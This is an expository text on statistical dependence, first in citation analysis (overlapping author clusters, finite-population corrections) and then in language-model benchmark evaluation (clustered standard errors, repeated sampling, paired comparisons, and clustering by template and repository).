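This example is easy to correct because the team writes with nobody else. In practice, researchers have different co-authors on different papers, and a paper with five authors belongs to five clusters.

Suppose Ana and Ben write paper 1, Ben and Chloe write paper 2, and Chloe and Dev write paper 3. If citations depend partly on who the authors are, papers 1 and 2 are correlated through Ben, and papers 2 and 3 are correlated through Chloe. Papers 1 and 3 share no author. An analyst grouping these papers into clusters must either split a correlated pair or put all three in one cluster. In a large field, chains like this can connect most of the active researchers, so keeping linked papers together may leave one very large cluster and no independent clusters to compare it with.

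The usual design effect therefore doesn't apply, since it requires separate clusters. The general formula for n papers with citation counts y₁ to yₙ is

variance of the mean = (1/n²) × ΣᵢΣⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ),

where the sum covers every pair of papers, including each paper paired with itself. The methods for overlapping clusters differ mainly in which covariances they include and how they estimate them.

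*Multiway clustering* leaves the average alone and widens the error bar. The analyst keeps one row per author entry and groups the rows in two ways, by paper and by author. The variance is then

V(paper) + V(author) − V(entry).

The first two terms are clustered variances under the two groupings, and V(entry) treats every row as its own cluster. Subtracting V(entry) avoids counting each row's variance twice, since both of the other terms include it.

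For the ten shared papers, V(paper) is 40, V(author) is zero because all ten authors have the same average, and V(entry) is 4. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 36, so the standard error is 6.0. This is three times the naive figure but slightly below the correct 6.3, as often happens with few clusters.

Multiway clustering still leaves out the covariance between Ana's entry for paper 1 and Chloe's entry for paper 2. These entries share neither a paper nor an author, but they are linked through Ben, who worked on both papers. To include this covariance, an analyst can list each paper once and add a covariance for every pair of papers with at least one author in common. Both methods need most pairs to be unrelated, so they would fail for a physics collaboration whose members all sign every paper.

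The alternative is to model the authors directly. Mutz and Daniel (2019) describe two ways to do this in *How to consider fractional counting and field normalization in the statistical modeling*. The first is a multilevel Poisson regression (a model for counts) that nests fractionally weighted papers within authors. Mutz and Daniel consider it less than ideal because a joint paper still appears once for each author.

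Their second approach is a *multiple-membership model*, in which each paper appears once and belongs to all of its authors. A simple version is

log(expected citations of paper i) = field baseline + Σⱼ wᵢⱼuⱼ,

where uⱼ is the lasting tendency of author j's papers to attract citations, and wᵢⱼ is author j's share of paper i. The shares for each paper add up to one.

If the tendencies of different authors are independent and have variance τ², the covariance between papers i and k on this logarithmic scale is τ²Σⱼwᵢⱼwₖⱼ. With equal shares, the covariance in the example is τ²/4 between papers 1 and 2, all of it from Ben, and zero between papers 1 and 3. The model can therefore represent the chain without dividing it.

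Mutz and Daniel applied both models to 254 scientists who work on social science methodology. In the multiple-membership model, the results no longer depended on how Mutz and Daniel divided credit among co-authors. Field normalisation accounted for 60% of the variance in citations, so an analyst who ignored fields could easily mistake differences between fields for differences between authors.

The multiple-membership model also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each author's tendency is stable over time and that a team's tendency is the weighted average of its members'. With equal weights, this averaging implies that the variance due to authors is a tenth as large for ten-author papers as for solo papers. If some large teams' tendencies are far above the average of their members', the model will not capture this.

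The duplication problem is worse in studies of collaboration networks that break each paper into pairs of co-authors, because a paper with ten authors becomes 45 observations. Lerner, Hâncean and Lomi (2023), in *Relational hyperevent models for the coevolution of coauthoring and citation networks*, warn that this inflates the number of observations and creates dependence between them, and they instead treat each publication as a single event. Their model compares each paper's actual authors and references with randomly chosen sets of the same size, and estimates what makes the actual combination more likely.

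Lerner and colleagues fitted the model to data on more than a million papers and authors and found that the same sets of papers tend to appear together repeatedly in reference lists. Two papers can therefore have correlated citation counts even if they share no author, because later researchers cite them together. Neither counting each paper once nor grouping papers by author removes this correlation. Lerner and colleagues also doubt that their model captures all the dependence between publications, so they use robust standard errors to account for some of what it misses.

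### Whether a complete record has a standard error

All of these methods aim for a more accurate standard error. But an analyst who studies a university usually has all of its papers in a database. A complete vote count doesn't need a margin of error, and it isn't obvious that an average over a complete set of papers should have a standard error either.

Schneider (2011), in *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments*, argues this point using a study of a medical researcher in Amsterdam whose 65 papers had an average normalised citation score of 0.91, with a standard error of 0.11. The study concluded that the score did not differ significantly from the world average of 1.

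Schneider replies that the 65 papers were probably all the available papers from the period, so there was no sampling error. The score was 0.91, and the remaining question was whether a shortfall of 0.09 was important. A defender of the test might treat the papers as one of many outcomes the same career could have produced. Schneider answers that nobody can know what process selected the career that actually happened.

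The imagined larger set is called a *superpopulation*, and Schneider considers the idea circular. Analysts define the superpopulation as the population the data would have come from if they were a random sample, then use it to justify treating the data as a random sample. Schneider accepts imaginary populations when a well-defined random process generates the data, as in radioactive decay, but doubts that the laws, customs and personal decisions that shape careers and citations amount to such a process.

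Nane and Kooijman (2018), in *A bootstrap analysis for finite populations*, studied all 6,224 papers in the Web of Science that Delft University of Technology published from 2006 to 2009. The papers' average normalised score was 1.275. Nane and Kooijman drew random samples from these papers and used ordinary bootstrapping to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average. The intervals were about 0.27 wide for samples of 1,000 papers and narrowed as the samples grew, but they did not shrink to zero even when the sample included all 6,224 papers and the average was therefore exact.

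The remedy for a random sample of n papers from a finite set of N is to multiply the standard error by

√[(N − n)/(N − 1)].

For Delft, this factor is 0.92 with 1,000 papers, 0.60 with 4,000 and zero with all 6,224. So Schneider is right if the target quantity is Delft's average score for those four years. Anyone who reports an error bar for the complete set must be estimating a different quantity.

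### Luck, and what could have been different

Williams and Bornmann (2014), in *Sampling Issues in Bibliometric Analysis*, offer two such targets, one of which is future performance. They argue that a complete record of past papers is only a sample if the aim is to predict what comes next, and they trace this argument to a 1941 paper on the use of census data. Evaluations often have this aim in practice, since a funder can't change what a university has already published.

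The other target is the process that produced the citations. If a coin is tossed a hundred times, another hundred tosses would probably give a different number of heads. Williams and Bornmann argue that citations also depend partly on luck, such as who reads a particular issue of a journal or hears about a paper from a colleague. A test can then help an analyst judge whether luck alone might explain a university's high score.

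This is a good answer to the claim that complete data leave nothing to infer. It is less convincing on Schneider's point about the process, because people can toss a coin again under the same conditions but cannot repeat a career. Waltman (2016), in *Conceptual difficulties in the use of statistical inference in citation analysis*, takes this point further by asking what would be allowed to change if the citation process were repeated. The paper might appear in another issue of the same journal or in another journal, or its authors might have chosen a different topic. Waltman argues there is no objective way to decide which of these count as random.

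He distinguishes randomness in the citations that a paper gets, in the papers that a researcher or institution produces, and in the researchers whom an institution employs. The choice can have a large effect on the standard error. In the example of ten authors with ten shared papers, it would be:

| What could have been different | What stays fixed | Standard error of average citations |
|---|---|---|
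| The citations to each paper | The ten papers | 1.0 |
| The papers the team wrote | The team | 6.3 |
| The researchers on the team | The institution | Cannot be estimated from one team |

The first row assumes that each paper's citations follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The variance of the average is then 10/10 = 1. The second row also includes the variance between papers, which is much larger.

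Waltman argues that Williams and Bornmann's statistical model doesn't match their examples of luck. The examples concern the citations that a given paper receives, but the model gives every paper from an institution the same chance of being highly cited, so it treats differences between the papers themselves as random. The resulting error bar measures a different uncertainty from the one in their examples. Waltman concludes that analysts should generally stick to descriptive statistics.

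Claveau (2016), in *There should not be any mystery*, agrees that Williams and Bornmann's division between random and non-random causes doesn't work, but argues that statistical inference doesn't need it. A coin toss may be determined by the coin's speed, angle and height, but people treat the result as random because they don't know those conditions precisely enough to predict it. In the same way, an analyst can treat citations as random without deciding which of their causes involve luck, as long as the analyst can't predict them with certainty and each possible value has some probability.

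Claveau's reply removes the need to sort causes into two kinds, but it does not settle Waltman's question about what stays fixed. A forecast for the same team and a forecast for the institution after it hires new staff involve different processes, so they need different error bars. This is a reason to state the target quantity and choose a model that fits it rather than give up inference altogether. Waltman may still be right that many readers of university rankings would misunderstand the result.

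The coin analogy also leaves out dependence, because coin tosses are independent while papers from the same project often succeed or fail together. In one of Claveau's illustrations, an institution tests whether its 200 papers tend to be more highly cited than average. Low percentiles mean high citation impact here, so a negative test statistic favors the institution. A statistic of −1.7 gives a one-sided P-value of 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the papers came from projects of five papers each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.25, the design effect would be 2, the statistic would shrink to −1.2, and the P-value would rise to about 0.115. The result would no longer be significant even with this modest dependence, though dependence could not plausibly overturn the comparison of climate researchers.

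### Confidence intervals and stability intervals

Thelwall (2017), in *Confidence intervals for normalised citation counts*, defends the use of intervals while conceding that their main assumption is false. He wants to estimate a group's *research capability*, its underlying ability to produce work that others cite, and treats the papers it wrote as a sample of those it might have written in similar circumstances. He thinks differences between papers matter more here than luck in who cites them. For example, he notes that papers by Michael Levitt, a Nobel Prize winner, had between 0 and 3,572 citations, a range too wide for such luck to explain.

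The usual confidence interval assumes that these papers are independent, which Thelwall says is untrue. One cause can affect many papers. For example, a group might get an early lead in a new topic and publish several highly cited papers on it, or an externally funded project might require it to write many papers that few people cite. Statistical methods exist for correlated data, but they require the analyst to know which papers are related, and Thelwall thinks nobody can know this fully.

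He therefore tested whether the intervals work in practice. He took 36 large single-discipline journals and the ten countries with the most articles in them. For each country and journal, he calculated a 95% confidence interval for one year's average citation score and checked whether later years' scores fell inside it. If capability changes slowly, most should, and the proportion should fall as the gap between the years grows. In 123,120 comparisons, moderately fewer than 95% of the later scores fell inside the interval, and the proportion declined over time.

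The later score has random error too, so a result below 95% is not in itself a sign of failure. If two years have equally many papers and nothing has changed, an interval from the first year should contain the second year's score about 83% of the time. With a design effect of 2 in both years, this would fall to about 67%. Thelwall allowed for the error in both scores by using bootstrapping to estimate the result for a gap of zero years. He regards the results as consistent with the intervals capturing capability, but not as proof that they do.

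The test is also easier for countries than it would be for small groups. A country's articles in one journal and year come from many teams, most of which probably contribute only one or two, so the design effect should be small. A laboratory's whole output may come from a few projects, so its interval could be far too narrow even if intervals for countries work well.

Waltman proposes *stability intervals*, like those in the Leiden Ranking, as an alternative. They show how much a score would change if the set of papers changed. A wide interval suggests that a few papers have a large effect on the score. The intervals require no superpopulation when they are used only to describe the existing record. Even Schneider accepts that they can be useful, provided that nobody uses them for statistical inference.

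Stability intervals are calculated in the same way as ordinary bootstrap confidence intervals, and Thelwall notes that they match his own model of research capability. The two kinds of interval differ in how people interpret them. Readers who see two universities with intervals that don't overlap will be tempted to conclude that one is truly better, which is the inference Waltman wants to avoid.

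Schneider points out that bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem of dependence either. In the example of ten shared papers, resampling the 100 author entries would give a standard error of about 2, while resampling the ten papers would give about 6. The Leiden Ranking avoids the mistake of resampling author entries by resampling papers, but it draws each paper separately, so it ignores dependence between papers from the same project. An analyst who knew the projects could resample whole projects instead, although papers that belong to several projects would bring back the problem of overlapping clusters.

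In the ranking's example, a university's interval of 14.1% to 16.5% correctly describes how much adding or removing individual papers changes its score. If related papers produced a design effect of 2, an interval for the university's research capability would run from about 13.6% to 17.0%.

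## Test questions that share a passage

Reading-comprehension tests for language models usually include several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage may get most of the questions about it wrong, so the outcomes are not independent. These clusters of questions are simpler than the clusters in citation data, because each question belongs to only one passage.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recommended clustered standard errors for language-model evaluations. Social scientists already used them for grouped data, but AI developers at the time mostly published benchmark scores without error bars and put the highest score in bold.

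He starts by treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an infinite superpopulation of possible questions. The target quantity is the model's average score over that whole superpopulation, which Miller regards as its underlying skill. For reading tests, he assumes instead that the passages are independent draws and that each brings its own questions with it. (Schneider's objection to superpopulations is weaker here than for careers, since people can write more passages of the same kind.)

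### The formula on six questions

Let sᵢ be the score on question i and s̄ the average over all n questions. Miller's formula for the variance of s̄ is

clustered variance = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / [n(n − 1)] + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

and the clustered standard error is its square root. The first term is the naive variance. The sum in the second term covers every pair of different questions about the same passage, counting each pair in both orders.

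A pair of scores from the same passage adds to the variance if both are on the same side of the average and subtracts from it if they are on opposite sides. If scores from the same passage are no more alike than other scores, these contributions roughly cancel and the naive variance is about right. The formula needs no separate estimate of ρ and allows passages to have different numbers of questions. The analyst only has to know which passage each question belongs to.

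Suppose a test has three passages with two questions each, and a model gets three of the six questions right:

| Passage | Scores | Deviations from 0.5 | Contribution to the second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | +0.5, +0.5 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | +0.5, −0.5 | 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |

The six squared deviations add up to 1.5, so the naive variance is 1.5 / (6 × 5) = 0.05 and the naive standard error is 0.224. The last column adds up to 0.5, and dividing by 6² gives 0.014. Adding this to the naive variance gives a clustered variance of 0.064 and a clustered standard error of 0.253, or about 25 percentage points.

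Because the passages are the same size, we can check this from their averages. These are 1, 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of their mean is 0.5/√3 = 0.289. Miller's formula gives a lower figure because it measures deviations from an average calculated from the same three passages. With hundreds of passages, the difference is negligible.

Clustering changes the standard error but not the model's score, which remains 0.5. If the passages with the most questions are also the hardest, they still pull the item-weighted mean down, and a clustered standard error does not show this. Fractional counting changes the average but leaves the naive standard error uncorrected.

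### Three benchmarks

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP tests reasoning about paragraphs of text, and RACE-H consists of reading questions from school examinations. MGSM has no passages, but it contains 250 school maths problems in ten languages each, so each problem is a cluster of ten. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors:

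| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many questions as DROP, but it gives a much more precise score. One reason is that DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has between three and four. The questions in RACE-H are also less alike. Working backwards from the design effect gives a ρ of about 0.09 for RACE-H and roughly 0.5 for DROP. (The figure for DROP is probably too high, because the calculation assumes passages of equal size.)

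For MGSM, the same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.28. This is low for ten versions of the same problem, so the translations provide a good deal of extra information. The 2,500 questions are worth about 700 independent ones, compared with 250 if a model always got each problem either right in all ten languages or wrong in all ten.

Miller also found two problems in the technical report on Llama 3, Meta's family of models. The report was unusual in giving confidence intervals, but those for reading tests were probably too narrow because their calculation didn't account for shared passages. The report also used √[s̄(1 − s̄)/n], the standard error for right-or-wrong scores, on tests that award partial credit. Partial scores vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same average, so this error made some intervals too wide.

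### More answers to the same question

Language models choose their answers partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For independent questions, Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance of the mean = [Var(x) + E(σ²)] / n,

where x is the model's expected score on a question and σ² is the variance of its individual answers around that expected score. Var(x) reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and E(σ²) is the average randomness of the answers.

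If the model answers every question K times and the analyst averages the scores, the second part becomes E(σ²)/K. The first part stays the same because repeating a question does not show how the model would do on a different one.

In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third. Four answers reduce it by half, six by five ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

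Answers to the same question are themselves a cluster, so Miller averages them first and calculates the standard error from those averages.

Tests with similar scores can differ greatly in how much results vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One task has word problems about tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent when answering the same table question repeatedly, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Repeated answers would therefore improve the estimate more on the logic task, while the table task needs more questions.

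Shared passages add a third source of variance. Let B be the variance in difficulty between passages, W the variance between questions within a passage, and A the randomness of the answers. With k passages of equal size and n questions in total,

variance of the mean = B/k + W/n + A/(nK).

Suppose that half of the 1/12 in Miller's example comes from differences between passages. B and W are then 1/24 each and A is 1/6, which gives:

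| Passages × questions per passage | Answers per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 7.9 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 10 × 10 | Unlimited | 6.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 1 | 6.5 |

Spreading the same 100 questions over 20 passages does more than any number of repeated answers.

If the analyst wants to estimate the model's score on these exact questions, B and W drop out, and the analyst can make the standard error as small as they like by collecting repeated answers to each question. NIST calls this score *benchmark accuracy* and the average over the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

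An evaluator could also remove the randomness by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance. On a true-or-false question, a model at zero temperature always gives its more probable answer. In the example above, it would always get half of the questions right and the other half wrong. Var(x) would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, which is the total variance of a single answer at the original temperature. The evaluator would gain nothing and could no longer reduce the variance by asking each question again.

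Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, the average score is 2/3 at the original temperature and 3/4 at zero. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This removes the randomness of the answers from the score without changing the model's behaviour.

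### Two models on the same questions

Most readers of benchmark results want to know which of two models is better. If both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences.

Suppose a second model takes the six-question test. It gets both questions about passage 1 right and the other four wrong, so it scores 0.33, while the first model scored 0.50. Its clustered standard error is 0.285. The models' results differ on only one question, and applying the clustered formula to the six question-by-question differences gives a standard error of 0.15 for the difference in scores. Treating the two scores as independent would give √(0.253² + 0.285²), or about 0.38.

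The standard error is smaller because both models found passage 1 easy and passage 3 hard. Those passages account for much of the uncertainty in each model's own score, but they have no effect on the difference. In general,

variance of the difference = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores. Miller expects r to be positive even for unrelated models. At a correlation of 0.5 and with equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance.

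Pairing removes only the difficulty that the models share. If one model is much stronger on the subject of a passage, it may do better on all of that passage's questions. The differences between the two models' scores are therefore still correlated within passages and also need a clustered standard error.

Miller illustrates this with two fictional models on MGSM, one scoring 75.3% and the other 78.0%. The naive standard error is 0.9 points for each model, which makes the 2.7-point gap just significant at the 5% level. Clustering raises the standard errors to 1.6 and 1.5 points. Pairing recovers some of the lost precision, but the standard error of the difference is still 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 6.1 points, so the second model may be no better than the first.

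Repeated answers are especially useful in paired comparisons because pairing has already removed much of the variance due to question difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 independent questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points when each model answers each question once. Ten answers per question reduce the difference detectable at that rate to 7.5 points.

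In another of his examples, detecting a 3-point difference with that reliability takes about 969 independent questions, even with no randomness in the answers. If the differences are correlated within passages, the test needs more questions than that.

### Small benchmarks

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many benchmarks are too small for this approximation. Difficult tests that need expert authors often have only tens or hundreds of questions. Dividing a large benchmark into subjects can also leave very few questions in each. FrontierMath, for example, has around 300 maths problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

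The confidence interval clearly fails when a model gets every question right, because the naive and clustered standard errors are both zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. If a model gets one of 20 questions wrong, the interval extends above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to check how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests at each rate for four test sizes from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping also performed poorly.

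They then simulated clustered questions by giving each passage its own success rate, which varied around the model's overall rate. In small samples, both the naive interval and Miller's clustered interval contained the true rate less often than they should have.

For independent right-or-wrong questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The *Wilson interval*, a standard formula, always stays between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian alternative treats all success rates as equally likely at first, then updates on the results, which gives a Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong) distribution for the true rate. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both methods put the lower end of a 95% interval at about 84%.

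For clustered questions, they recommend a hierarchical Bayesian model with two unknowns: the AI's overall success rate and how much that rate varies between passages. A computer draws many possible pairs of values and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of correct answers on every passage. The weighted draws give an interval for the overall rate. In the clustered simulation, this was the only method with accurate coverage at every sample size.

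The Bayesian method had an advantage in this comparison because it assumed the same distributions that generated the data, which guarantees that its intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested it on success rates that did not match its assumptions. Its coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the usual intervals.

The simulated questions were also more strongly correlated than those in some real benchmarks. Their distributions imply an average ρ of about 0.6, compared with about 0.09 for RACE-H. The clustered interval would probably have looked better with a weaker correlation.

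Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual methods work with thousands of questions. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) supports this for clustered data. Its simulations used 10,000 observations in clusters of about 3 to 100, so there were always at least 100 clusters. Intervals with a cluster-robust variance reached 95% coverage, while those that ignored the clusters had lower coverage.

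Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data of this kind. Anglin's adjusted versions of the Wilson interval and the similar Agresti–Coull interval now offer a simpler alternative for small tests.

### Software and official guidance

Evaluators can now easily calculate clustered standard errors in Inspect, the open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Inspect added them in February 2025, three months after Miller's paper (Inspect's *CHANGELOG.md*, 2025). An evaluator labels each question with its cluster and names that label when requesting the standard error. Otherwise, Inspect calculates the naive standard error.

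Inspect's *Scoring Metrics* also describes two confidence intervals that allow for clusters. One uses a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For the three-passage test, it multiplies the standard error by 4.30 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval wider than the whole range from 0% to 100%. The other, a Wilson interval based on the effective sample size, would run from about 15% to 85%, which is probably still too narrow without Anglin's adjustment to the degrees of freedom.

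By default, Inspect averages repeated answers to a question before calculating the standard error, as Miller advises. If an evaluator turns this off, Inspect calculates the standard error as if every answer were a separate observation, unless the evaluator clusters the answers by question.

The evaluator still has to choose the right clusters. The example in Inspect's documentation groups the questions in GPQA, a science benchmark, by category. If the categories are physics, chemistry and biology, there are only three clusters, and they are not a random sample of subjects. An evaluator interested in those three sciences should treat them as fixed and, within each science, cluster the questions that share a source.

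Official guidance is less specific about clustering. According to NIST's announcement, its report AI 800-3 recommends stating which kind of accuracy an evaluation measures. The report also applies *generalized linear mixed models*, a type of hierarchical model, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. The announcement discusses variation between questions and between answers to the same question, but does not mention clustered standard errors. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists HiBayES, AISI's own hierarchical method, among its work.

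The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives shared advice from the network's ten members, which include the UK, the US and the European Union. It tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per question and use a power analysis to choose the number of questions. It also says that more diverse questions reduce the risk of "shared idiosyncrasies" affecting the results. But it gives no advice on clustered questions, and evaluators who count these as independent in a power analysis will use too few questions.

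The same guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's questions to tune prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final score. On a 500-question benchmark, that leaves only 100 to 150 questions, few enough for the problems that Bowyer and colleagues describe. The guidance also says that the two sets must not overlap. An evaluator should divide a reading test by passage, because dividing it by question could put the same text in both sets.

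## Maths templates and software repositories: many problems from few sources

An evaluator limited to 100 questions also has to decide how many sources to draw them from. Qiu measured how this choice affects the spread of test scores by varying the number of sources while keeping the number of problems fixed. Qiu drew many small tests from a large pool of problems whose overall score was known, and so could observe the spread directly instead of calculating it from a formula.

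The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) describes how annotators made each template from a question in GSM8K, an older benchmark. They marked which names and numbers could change, which values each could take, and any conditions, such as divisibility, that kept the answer a whole number. A program can then fill in the template as often as needed.

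Qiu used 250 templates at three levels of difficulty, with 20 variants of each. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered every problem 64 times. Qiu then drew 1,000 tests of each design, always with 100 problems, 16 answers per problem and the same mix of difficulty:

| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
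|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 |

Coverage is the share of intervals that contained the score for the whole pool. The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, because every design used 100 problems and the formula treats them as independent. With ten templates, the interval did not contain the whole-pool score about half the time. If two models were each tested on a separate draw of ten templates, a 10-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

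### Why the textbook formula fell short

Qiu also tested whether an evaluator could predict this loss of precision from pilot data. The pilot used templates based on 15 of the 100 original questions, and Qiu checked the predictions on templates from the other 85. The pilot gave an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.74, so by the usual design effect, the standard deviation with ten templates should be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times the standard deviation with 100. The measured ratio was 3.52.

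The formula was accurate for the ten-template test. The ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points, and multiplying it by 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the actual 9.2. The formula overestimated the standard error for the test with 100 templates.

The reason is that the pool was finite. The 100-template test used 40 of the 85 templates at the main level, 30 of the 85 at the next and 30 of the 40 at the hardest. A test that includes so much of the pool can't differ much from it. Likewise, the average for a sample of Delft's papers became exact once the sample included every paper.

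For a single level of difficulty, the variance is

(1 − k/T) × B/k + (1 − m/N) × W/n + A/(nK),

where the test uses k of the T templates in the pool and m of the N variants of each, for n problems in total. B, W, A and K have the same meanings as for reading passages, with templates in place of passages. The factors (1 − k/T) and (1 − m/N) are the finite-population corrections.

A rough calculation shows how much they matter. Averaged over the three levels, (1 − k/T) is about 0.48 for the test with 100 templates and 0.95 for the test with ten. Taking 0.74 of the variance as lying between templates and 0.26 as everything else, the ratio of the two variances is

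(10 × 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.26) / (0.48 × 0.74 + 0.26) ≈ 11.9,

and its square root is about 3.4. Without the two correction factors, the same calculation gives 2.77 again. Qiu's full formula, which also corrects for the limited number of variants, gives 3.49.

The corrections are right only if the aim is to estimate the score on this particular pool, not on school maths problems in general. Qiu therefore advises widening an ordinary interval from ten templates by a factor of about 2.8, rather than 3.5, when the templates come from a larger pool.

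Evaluators can also use the formula for planning. For a standard deviation of at most 4 points from 100 problems, 50 templates with two problems each are enough. With 20 templates, doubling the problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

### Repositories that share little

Qiu's other main test used SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI system has to fix reported problems in real software. Its 500 tasks come from 12 Python repositories, each holding the code of one project. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) notes that one of them, the web framework Django, makes up 46% of the benchmark.

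OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions during training. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do. The benchmark suited Qiu's purpose because 129 usable public submissions came with results for every task.

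Tasks from one repository share a codebase, its conventions and its maintainers, so one might expect them to be as closely related as variants of a maths problem. But ρ was only 0.037, a twentieth of the figure for templates. Qiu estimated it from ten randomly chosen submissions and predicted how much the standard deviation would grow for the other 119, compared with drawing 40 tasks at random:

| Repositories × tasks per repository | Textbook prediction | Prediction with finite-population corrections | Measured ratio |
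|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

Taking all 40 tasks from two repositories increased the standard deviation by a quarter, which made them as informative as about 26 random tasks. The textbook formula would have predicted almost a fourfold increase at the ρ of the maths templates. An evaluator therefore learns little about the size of the correlation from knowing that tasks share a source, and has to measure it.

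Even this small ρ matters for the whole benchmark, because its clusters are large. *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*, a review of medical studies from 2010 to 2020, notes that values below 0.03 are common and can greatly reduce a trial's power. Django supplies about 230 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the average task belongs to a repository with about 130 tasks. At a ρ of 0.037, the design effect for the whole benchmark would be about 5.7, so the 500 tasks would provide only as much evidence about Python repositories in general as about 87 independent tasks.

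Drawing tasks from eight repositories gave slightly more precision than drawing them at random. Only ten repositories had at least five tasks, so a draw of eight covered most of them evenly, while the share from each repository varied in a random draw. When all the tasks came from one repository, only Django, SymPy and Sphinx had enough, and the prediction was less accurate.

Even on the same benchmark, ρ varied between submissions, with the middle 90% ranging from 0.007 to 0.073. Much of the correlation came from differences in task difficulty. When Qiu removed these by comparing tasks that other submissions solved about equally often, the median ρ fell to 0.012.

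The choice of repositories also affected the average score. Qiu gave every eligible repository the same chance of selection, and the resulting scores were 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. This is roughly the gap between a cluster-weighted and an item-weighted mean. The lower scores imply that tasks from the larger repositories were easier on average. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the gap.

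### Too few clusters to correct from

Clustered standard errors estimate the variation between sources from the sources in the test. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates or repositories, uses the same information. Qiu found that its intervals became less reliable as the number of sources fell:

| Test | Sources | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 templates | 0.97 |
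| GSM-Symbolic | 20 templates | 0.93 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 templates | 0.85 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 repositories | 0.91 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 repositories | 0.82 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 repositories | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 repository | 0.00 |

With one repository, every redraw produces the same 40 tasks and the same score, so the interval has no width. With two, the only information about how repositories differ is the gap between their average scores. If both happen to be easy, the gap is small and the interval is narrow, even though the score is far too high.

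The bootstrap also tends to underestimate the variance, as Miller's formula does on the three-passage test, because both measure deviations from the sample's own average. With k equal-sized sources, the bootstrap's estimate is on average (k − 1)/k of the true variance. This hardly matters with 50 templates, but with two repositories the estimate is half the true variance.

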